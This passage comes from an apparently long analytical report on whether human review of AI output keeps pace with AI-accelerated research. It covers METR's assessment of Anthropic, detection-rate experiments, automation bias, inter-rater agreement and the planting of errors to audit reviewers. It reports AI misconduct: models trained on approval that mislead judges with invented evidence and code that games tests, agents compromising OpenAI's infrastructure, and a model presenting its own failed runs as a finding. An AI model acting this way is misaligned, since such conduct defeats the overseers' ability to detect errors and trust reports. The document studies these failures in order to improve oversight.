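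Researchers at OpenAI also ask each other for help less often. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical support have declined, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with their experiments. OpenAI treats this as a sign that agents have removed a bottleneck, and it may well be. But those conversations also spread knowledge of how the systems work, as code review does, and productivity figures would not measure the loss of that knowledge.

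### METR's outside assessment of Anthropic

Company figures are more credible if an outsider can see the data behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look published by an outside group. METR had a small team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, inside the company for the eleven weeks ending on 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team members held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

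METR's list of what it saw, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes data on training methods and training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of its speed-up and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

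METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, and other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

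These results are relevant to how much oversight is needed, because a company that improves its models twice as fast has about half as long to understand each advance before the next one. They don't include an estimate of how well people check the work. The assessment also shares a limitation with OpenAI's success rates, because the evidence is strongest for tasks with clear answers.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose this and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is plausible because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to a competitor. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions also covered the analysis of bottlenecks,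 which might have shown whether human review was still slowing anything down.

METR says that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", but they can still learn something by comparing Anthropic's public and private reports. In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

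The assessment also gives a reason to distrust staff estimates. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The two numbers can both be right, because people can work much faster without the company's models improving at the same rate, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. A survey asking researchers how well they understand Claude's work would have similar problems.

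A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. METR also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic now plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its internal risk teams', and to have them monitor measures like those it published in September.

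### Monitored, stoppable and understood

Descriptions of human oversight often fail to distinguish three claims: that a machine monitored the work, that a person could have stopped it, and that a person understood it. Each can be true without the others. For example, a monitor may find nothing suspicious in a change to the training code, and an engineer may have the power to reject the change, even though nobody at the company can explain what it does.

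Being able to stop an AI's action helps little if the person doesn't recognise the danger. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. *Approval is not oversight* (Unless, 2026) reports results that Anthropic published in August from a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Users approved 97% of the requests, and human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. Anthropic released these numbers when it made automatic mode the default in Claude Code, so they support a decision it had already made. Its own researchers may also be more careful than the testers. Even so, the gap between human review and the automated check is very large. By this measure, replacing the prompts with the automated check would make users safer, but they would know less about what the agent did.

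A company also has to find out that something is wrong before it can stop the work. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service in which it trained models. It also paused, for two weeks, one kind of training on the latest models it intended to release. It then expanded its monitoring coverage.

Bodkin and colleagues claim that no frontier laboratory publishes a figure for how well people understand AI output. The reports from Anthropic and OpenAI support this claim. Anthropic's 26% figure is about who leads the research, and its 100% figure is about what software monitors. OpenAI's intervention rate suggests that people were engaged, but a person who redirects an agent because a test failed may not know why it failed.

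The closest thing to a figure on understanding comes from Anthropic's workforce study. Fortin, whose company sells a tool for managing agents' requests, reports that even non-technical staff would need more than half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. This estimate doesn't measure how much staff actually read, though few people could spend half the week on reading alone.

The same study found that "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. According to Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, meta-work includes checking output, managing agents, writing their standing instructions and building monitors, so checking itself could have increased or decreased. Neely also doubts the finding that agents in these sessions spend 80% of their time waiting for people,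 because that time includes the hours after someone goes home for the night.

One Anthropic employee, quoted in *When AI builds itself*, described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". One remark doesn't show how common the experience is. A company could find out by taking a random sample of merged changes and running the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

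It would be unreasonable to expect a perfect score, because engineers have always depended on code that they hadn't read and couldn't explain. But when people wrote the code, its author had usually understood it at some point, and colleagues could ask them about it. When Claude writes a change and another copy of Claude reviews it, it's possible that no person has ever understood it. The most useful figure might therefore be the share of merged work that at least one person at the company understands.

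## Experiments on how accurately people judge AI output

Platform records and company reports don't contain the detection rate, so experimenters measure it by asking qualified people to judge outputs whose correctness the experimenters already know, then counting the mistakes. A false acceptance is a wrong output judged right, and a false rejection is a right output judged wrong. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that judges accept, so it equals 100% minus the detection rate. Many experiments also ask judges how confident they are, because a reviewer who feels unsure can ask a colleague, while one who feels certain will probably approve the work without asking.

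*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) has a typical design. The researchers used AI to extract five facts, such as a study's location, from each of a set of science news articles, and arranged for about 30% of the answers to be wrong. Participants judged each answer using the original document, the three most relevant passages or an AI-written explanation. The researchers assigned these aids at random because careful people might otherwise have chosen the full document. They recorded accuracy, confidence, time taken and how often participants accepted an answer.

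Such experiments probably overestimate how often people catch errors in everyday review. Participants know that some answers are wrong and that researchers will score their judgments, and people find errors more easily when errors are common. Experiments can also underestimate detection rates, because participants often judge unfamiliar material under time pressure, without the colleagues and tools they would have at work.

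### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, the training also rewards whatever made those answers look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge the same model's output before and after RLHF.

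In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, hired through a freelancing site, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write tests. The reading task used two versions of the training, one based on human judgements of similar answers and the other on general ratings of chatbot replies.

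| Before → after training | Reading, task-specific ratings | Reading, general ratings | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Detection rate | 59.0% → 34.9% | 53.3% → 29.8% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

Training the model raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made its answers more correct. In one version of the reading task, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. The programming judges did not try less hard after the training. They spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

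The trained model became better at getting past the checks people use. Its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so judges relied on a few simple tests, which the programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but only the trained model's program passed the judge's tests.

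When Wen and colleagues trained a model on whether its answers were correct, rather than on approval, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. The damage therefore seems to come from flaws in the approval signal. However, the models were tiny by today's standards, and the programming experiment used passing the two simplest tests as a stand-in for human approval. The figures may not apply to current systems or to engineers reviewing code they know well.

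A detection rate depends on the AI as well as the reviewer. Yu and colleagues found rising approval among regular GitHub reviewers, but this is weak evidence of better work, since approval in Wen's programming task rose by about 14 points with almost no gain in correctness.

### Automation bias among experts

Automation bias is the tendency to adopt a machine's advice without checking it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey distinguish this bias from complacency, a general tendency to rely on automated advice, and attribute both to how people divide limited attention. Research on automation bias long predates chatbots. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a 1997 study by Mosier and colleagues of decisions in highly automated cockpits.

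To show that wrong advice itself does harm, an experiment has to compare people who received it with people who received no advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises trials of AI in medicine, describes one in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases and randomly varied the AI's recommendations. Systematically biased recommendations made the clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

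In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy of 46 dermatology physicians before and after they saw an AI system's answers. The system searches medical literature and cites its sources. For each of 16 questions, the physicians first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse. Across 736 decisions, the physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

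In 48 of these decisions the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 31 of them, or 65%. But the result depended heavily on the citations:

- When physicians saw no support for the AI's answer in its sources, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions.
- When they thought a source did support it, they kept their own in 8 of 23.

Careful reviewers should read the sources, and doing so usually helped. The AI was right on 93% of questions where physicians found a supporting citation and on 66% of the others. Because citations are normally good evidence, one that seems to support a wrong answer is dangerous. But Chanda and colleagues did not assign citations at random, and a physician who already found the AI's answer plausible may have read the source more generously. The 23 decisions are also too few to give a precise rate.

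Automation bias can look negligible or serious depending on the denominator researchers use. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. Their accuracy fell after they adopted a wrong AI prediction in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The AI was wrong in 120 of those observations, so this happened in 10% of the cases where it could have. The 0.2% is the better figure for a hospital deciding whether to use this tool, but the 10% is a better guide to what would happen with a less accurate one.

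If experts caught the AI's errors and accepted its correct answers, an expert with AI would do better than the AI alone. The randomised trials that *AI Consilium* summarises don't reliably find this. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In another of their trials, on managing patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion before or after they did, but the physicians did not automatically improve on the AI's own performance.

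If a physician adds nothing to the AI's accuracy, the physician must be missing its errors, replacing some of its right answers with wrong ones, or both. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found people making the second mistake. It showed participants truthful and deceptive statements with an AI's verdict on each, and they wrongly rejected verdicts in which the AI confidently called a statement deceptive. A review process that demands more scepticism could therefore catch more AI errors and still make decisions worse.

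Experts can also miss more errors than they might expect when they check an AI's judgements. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then checked an AI's ratings of the same videos, some of which contained planted errors. They flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. They changed their own ratings in only 21% of the instances where the AI was wrong and 17% of those where it was right, so the AI had little influence on their ratings in either case.

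### When the right answer is itself a judgement

Professional work often lacks the answer key that reading questions and exam-style cases have, and the measured error rate then depends on whose standard the experimenters use. METR (2026) demonstrated this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects that marks each solution by running tests. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

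The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor style, breaking other code and failing to fix the original problem. METR also gave them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore measured the models' scores relative to that 68%. After this adjustment, the models' solve rate was on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

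The same data can show that the maintainers wrongly rejected a lot of correct work or that the tests wrongly accepted a lot of poor work, depending on whether the standard is passing the tests or being fit to merge. The 68% suggests that much of the disagreement comes from where reviewers set the threshold for merging. The maintainers rated 85% of the human-written solutions as at least 80% of the way to being ready to merge, so they often asked for changes to solutions they thought were nearly good enough.

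METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and the models are now old.

Human annotators can also mark failures as successes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), researchers re-examined 30 recorded agent runs that annotators had marked as successful and judged 8 to be failures. An experiment scored against the original labels would have marked a reviewer wrong for spotting those failures.

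Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has its staff grade AI on the group's own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it.

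In one of the mistakes, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The mistake would be easy to approve because the code had run and the numbers were real. A reviewer would have had to question the set-up to notice the problem.

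In November, Epoch tested six newer models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two that lead Epoch's index of many benchmarks. A top benchmark score therefore doesn't mean that a model's work can go unchecked. The graders may have had a stake in the result, since they were judging whether AI can do their own jobs, and tasks from one organisation may not represent other kinds of work.

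Models can also favour their own output when they grade work, which is a problem for companies that use AI to relieve human reviewers. More capable models may not fix this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more so.

### Whether using AI weakens the skill to check it

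Reviewers learn to spot faults partly by making and fixing their own. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI interferes with this learning. They gave 52 people, most of them freelance or professional programmers, up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

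The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining faults in code). The group without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which probably explains the difference. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

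Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. The four people who had the AI write all the code averaged 39%, and the four who repeatedly asked it to fix or verify their code averaged 24%. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. Two people who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. It would be hard to tell these two from the people who delegated everything by looking only at a log of the generated code. But participants chose their own way of working, so those who scored higher may simply have been more curious or more skilled.

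The experiment measured how well people learn something new, not whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have. It also did not test whether people with lower scores would miss more errors when reviewing code. It used a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect the loss in learning to be larger with agents, which require less thought from the user.

Other experiments disagree about whether using AI improves or worsens people's later performance without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of them. In supervised tests with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised later scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. In trials with 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues found that people did better with AI help but worse once it was removed. In both studies, as in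 Shen and Tamkin's, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for finished work.

People who use AI may also know less about the work they submit. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had coded without AI could accurately recall a line of their own program immediately afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used it. Two days later, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Remembering a line is a crude measure of understanding, but students who could not recall any would probably struggle to explain their code to a reviewer.

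### Disagreement between judges

When nobody can supply the right answer, an organisation can still ask two people to judge the same outputs and see how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading, because two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the work. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

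A kappa of 1 means that the judges always agree, and 0 means that they agree only as often as chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 outputs:

| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer accepts** | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| **First reviewer rejects** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 88 of the 100 outputs. If each had accepted 90% at random, both would have accepted 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both would have rejected 1 (0.1 × 0.1), making 82 agreements by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, which means their agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

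A fall in kappa could mean that the work is harder to judge, the judges are weaker or the standard is vaguer. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news, gives an example of a vague standard. Professional fact-checkers agreed so poorly on whether claims were true that the researchers had senior experts settle the labels. One of those experts then reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and the fact-checkers had called true. In 60% of them, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous, for instance an article saying that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. Some judges would call that sentence false and others would call it loosely true, and better training in fact-checking wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

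Kappa can also fall because the AI has improved. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of errors, wrongly reject 10% of good outputs and make their mistakes independently. If 30% of outputs are faulty, they agree 73% of the time and kappa is 0.28. If better models cut the share of faulty outputs to 5%, agreement rises to 80.5% but kappa drops to 0.11, even though the reviewers are as good as before. Rejections have become rarer, and more of them are false alarms, which the two reviewers seldom raise on the same output. An organisation that tracks kappa should therefore also report how often each reviewer rejects work.

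High agreement between judges doesn't show that they are accurate, because they can miss the same errors. If 10 of 100 outputs are faulty and both reviewers reject the same two faulty outputs and accept the rest, kappa is 1 but the detection rate is 20%. Something like this happened in Wen's programming task, where different judges' verdicts on the same program had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, their verdicts would have had a correlation of only about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49) with each other. They evidently made mistakes on the same programs, probably because they all relied on similar simple tests.

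### Tracking accuracy as AI improves

A single experiment measures the detection rate for one group of people and one generation of AI. Finding out whether human checking is keeping pace would require repeating the measurement. For example, a standing panel of qualified judges could assess a batch of AI outputs every few months. Each batch would contain three types of item.

Anchor items stay the same from round to round, so a change in accuracy on them must come from the judges or the conditions. Fresh items come from the AI systems in use at the time, because a 2024 model's mistakes are a poor test of whether people can catch a 2026 model's. The remaining items are questions that nobody can answer yet, such as whether a promising research idea will work or a forecast will come true. Judges record a verdict and a confidence level, and the organisers mark both once the answer is known.

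| Detection rate on anchor items | Detection rate on fresh items | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Judges are keeping pace with the AI |
| Steady | Falling | The AI's remaining errors are harder to find |
| Falling | Falling | The judges' skills, effort or standards have changed |
| Rising | Steady | Judges are improving or have learned the anchors, while new errors get harder |

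Anchors become less useful if judges remember them. Wen and colleagues made sure that no judge saw the same question twice, and a panel could do the same by dividing its anchors among the members and rotating them. The panel would also have to keep the anchors private, in case a company trains a model on them. New members should join every round, because people who have sat on a panel for two years will have had more practice than ordinary reviewers.

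New test items need an answer key, which takes experts much longer to produce than a routine verdict, and those experts may share the panel's blind spots. Questions whose answers become known later avoid the need for an expert key, but a 2026 verdict that the organisers can mark only in 2028 is weak evidence of how well people judge the AI of 2028. Such questions also may not resemble most delegated work.

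The panel should judge a random subset of items with AI help and the rest without. Reviewers increasingly have AI help in practice, and the comparison would show whether it improves their accuracy or makes them more trusting. Panelists need supervision to keep them from using AI on the other items. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another platform where they could record screens.

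Wen and colleagues designed their payments to discourage judges from answering "50%", so they warn against reading the confidence levels as true probabilities. A panel could instead use a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which judges expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Organisers could then check whether judges who claim 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

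The panel would need about 385 judgements of faulty outputs in each round to have an 80% chance of noticing that the detection rate on fresh items had fallen from 60% to 50%. If 30% of the items were faulty, it would need nearly 1,300 judgements in total, which would take more than 200 hours at ten minutes each. That is only somewhat more than the 150 hours of human work in Wen's study, and a large AI company could easily afford it. The panel would need more judgements than this because verdicts from the same person, or on the same item, tend to be similar.

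None of the experiments described here tested the same judges or items again after AI had improved, and the three measures that Anthropic published in September don't include such a series of tests either. METR's study of maintainers followed a smaller one, but METR warns that the two are not strictly comparable, because in the first study its own staff did the reviewing and the changes were far longer.

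Epoch's grading comes closest to measuring whether human checking keeps pace, because it repeats similar tasks with each new generation of models. But Epoch is measuring the models, and it takes the graders' verdicts as correct. If the graders became worse at noticing errors, the AI would appear to improve in Epoch's results.

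## Planted errors and independent double review

A test panel measures how well people judge AI output when they know they are being tested. An organisation can measure the detection rate of its everyday review by planting known errors in the review queue and counting how many reviewers catch. It can also have two people review the same work separately, and use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many errors both missed.

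### Fake threats and known cancers

Many airports routinely plant errors in baggage screening. Security officers who inspect X-ray images of bags almost never see a real bomb, so software adds pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, a practice called threat image projection. Officers get regular feedback, and the airport measures each officer's hit rate, the share of fake threats they caught. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again.

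Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that officers at one European airport had an average hit rate of 88% for fake threats projected into X-ray images. That probably overstates how often they would catch a real weapon. When 51 officers rated a sample of the airport's images, they judged 34% unrealistic. Some fakes seemed to pass through another object, or were where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Of the images with a fake inside a bag, 8% looked unrealistic, compared with 65% of those with a fake among loose items in a tray. The hit rate is still useful for comparing officers, because those who catch more fakes also do better in a certification test.

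The fakes also make threats more common, which matters because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image, become less willing to report a target and raise fewer false alarms.

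Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on experts at work. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

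Doctors from one practice had a detection rate of 88% in a test session and 70% at work on the same images. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, since the radiologists knew that the test session was a study. In another task, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, possibly because the lesions were fairly easy to see.

An organisation should therefore plant errors slowly. In the example from the first section, reviewers check 800 outputs a month, of which 40 are faulty. Planting 40 more in one month would nearly double the error rate they see, from 5% to 9.5%, and might make them better at finding errors. Planting four a month would raise it only to about 5.5%, but planting all 40 would take ten months.

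### Planted defects in AI-written work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short Python tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. On some tasks the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. For example, one function added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero.

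Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did something beyond running the required checks, such as trying an example or asking the agent to look again. But they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 attempts, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. A log of review activity would have recorded most of the failed attempts as checked.

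Researchers also plant errors to test AI reviewers, which matters for human oversight because many people now rely on them. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The errors ranged from typos to an abstract that contradicted the paper. The best system found 71% of the errors in astrophysics, and a different one found 81% in machine learning. Three leading models with the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. Each system also reviewed a clean copy of every paper, and most had false-positive rates below 10%.

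The clean copies are essential because they show how often a reviewer rejects sound work. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested the checks on AI-written scientific code with 65 planted defects and 69 harmless changes. Automatic checks and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of the defects. Different models tested as the reviewer caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them, but also wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the harmless changes. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most harmless changes. The study also recorded the reason for each rejection, and in two of 46 cases the reviewer rejected a faulty change for a reason other than the planted defect, so not every rejection should count as a detection.

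AI companies use similar tests to find out whether their own monitoring would notice misbehaviour by their AI systems.

### From caught errors to escaped errors

Suppose the team in the example plants 40 errors over ten months and its reviewers catch 28. The estimated detection rate is 70%, but with only 40 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82%.

The team can now estimate how many real errors escape. In a typical month, its reviewers check 80% of 1,000 outputs and find 24 errors. If the checked outputs are a random sample, the estimated total number of errors is 24 divided by the coverage (80%) and by the detection rate.

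| Detection rate | Errors in all 1,000 outputs | Errors found | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (low end) | 55 | 24 | 31 |
| **70% (estimate)** | **43** | **24** | **19** |
| 82% (high end) | 37 | 24 | 13 |

The true figure in the example was 26 escaped errors, which is within the range but well above the central estimate. The range leaves out chance variation in the 24 errors found, so the real uncertainty is wider. The estimate is still much better than the review records alone, which were consistent with anything from 6 escaped errors to several hundred.

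Smaller tests give less precise estimates. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that AI auditors caught 10 of 12 planted defects, which gives an interval of 55% to 95% for the catch rate. A team would need to plant about 320 errors to measure a rate near 70% to within five points either way. Small teams could pool their results, but a pooled figure would hide differences between them.

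### Objections to planted errors

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, or different in other ways. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short Python functions with one planted bug each. Claude found all the textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. For bugs that a reviewer could recognise only with knowledge of a particular field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. Human results also vary by task. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the defect in 75% of attempts at the refund task but in only 8% at another. A detection rate of 70% therefore depends on the chosen errors as much as on the reviewers.

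One reply is to plant real errors from the past. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers this way, with 865 bugs that developers had caught in review and others they found only after merging the code. The second group is more useful because those bugs had already got past a reviewer, as had the bugs in Anthropic's look back at past claude.ai incidents. But both collections leave out errors nobody has ever noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

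Another reply is that an organisation can learn from the trend even if the level is wrong, as long as it keeps some planted errors the same and adds new kinds over time, as a test panel does with anchor and fresh items.

Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that airport officers could start looking for signs of a fake image instead of weapons. The radiologists' experience suggests that this is avoidable when the planted cases are realistic and infrequent. Each radiologist saw only about eight in nine months.

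Knowing that errors have been planted can make people more careful, even if they can't identify any particular one. After participants in the Python experiment saw their results halfway through, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One said that failing a task had made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may explain some of the improvement, and the extra care may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. Those 11 attempts came from six people, so this is weak evidence.

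Extra care from reviewers is good for safety but makes the detection rate harder to interpret. An organisation that plants errors for one month measures review when reviewers are unusually careful. If it plants them all the time, as airports do, the extra care becomes part of normal review and the measured rate should be closer to the true one.

The last objection is the work involved. Somebody has to make each error, confirm that it is one and make sure it never reaches users. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy and changing one thing at a time. The programs in the test with 12 defects were very short, and the expert needed only about five minutes to check each pair of correct and faulty versions. Realistic errors in a large project would take much longer. Evans and colleagues had to invent names and record numbers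 for their patients, write plausible histories and keep the cases out of official reports. They called the process challenging but thought it could become a routine part of quality control.

Four planted errors a month would add only 0.5% to the example team's review workload. A planted defect in live software is more dangerous than a fake patient, though, because other people may build on the code before anyone removes it. The review system should therefore block the change automatically as soon as a reviewer approves it. Managers should also tell staff that they plant errors, without saying when. The radiologists had agreed in advance to take part.

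### Estimating the errors that two reviewers miss

Double review uses capture-recapture and needs no planted errors. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 errors in a document and reviewer B, working separately, finds 10. Six of the errors are on both lists. B found 6 of A's 12 errors, or half. If B is just as likely to find an error that A missed as one that A found, then B finds about half of all the errors in the document. B's 10 errors are therefore about half of the total:

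total errors ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 got past both of them. Of the estimated 20 errors, A found 12, a detection rate of 60%, and B found 10, a rate of 50%. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) explains that many more errors probably remain if only one inspector found most of the known ones, and few remain if several inspectors found the same ones.

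The reviewers must not see each other's comments, so an ordinary pull request discussion wouldn't work. Somebody also has to confirm that each reported error is real and decide when two comments describe the same one. Small mistakes in this matching can greatly change the estimated number of errors that both reviewers missed. With 5 errors in common instead of 6, the estimate rises from 4 to 7. With 7 in common, it falls to about 2. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, therefore recommend reporting a range instead of a single number.

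The method also takes a lot of reviewing. At an error rate of 5%, two people would each have to review about 400 outputs for the sample to contain 20 errors.

### How the method did on software inspections

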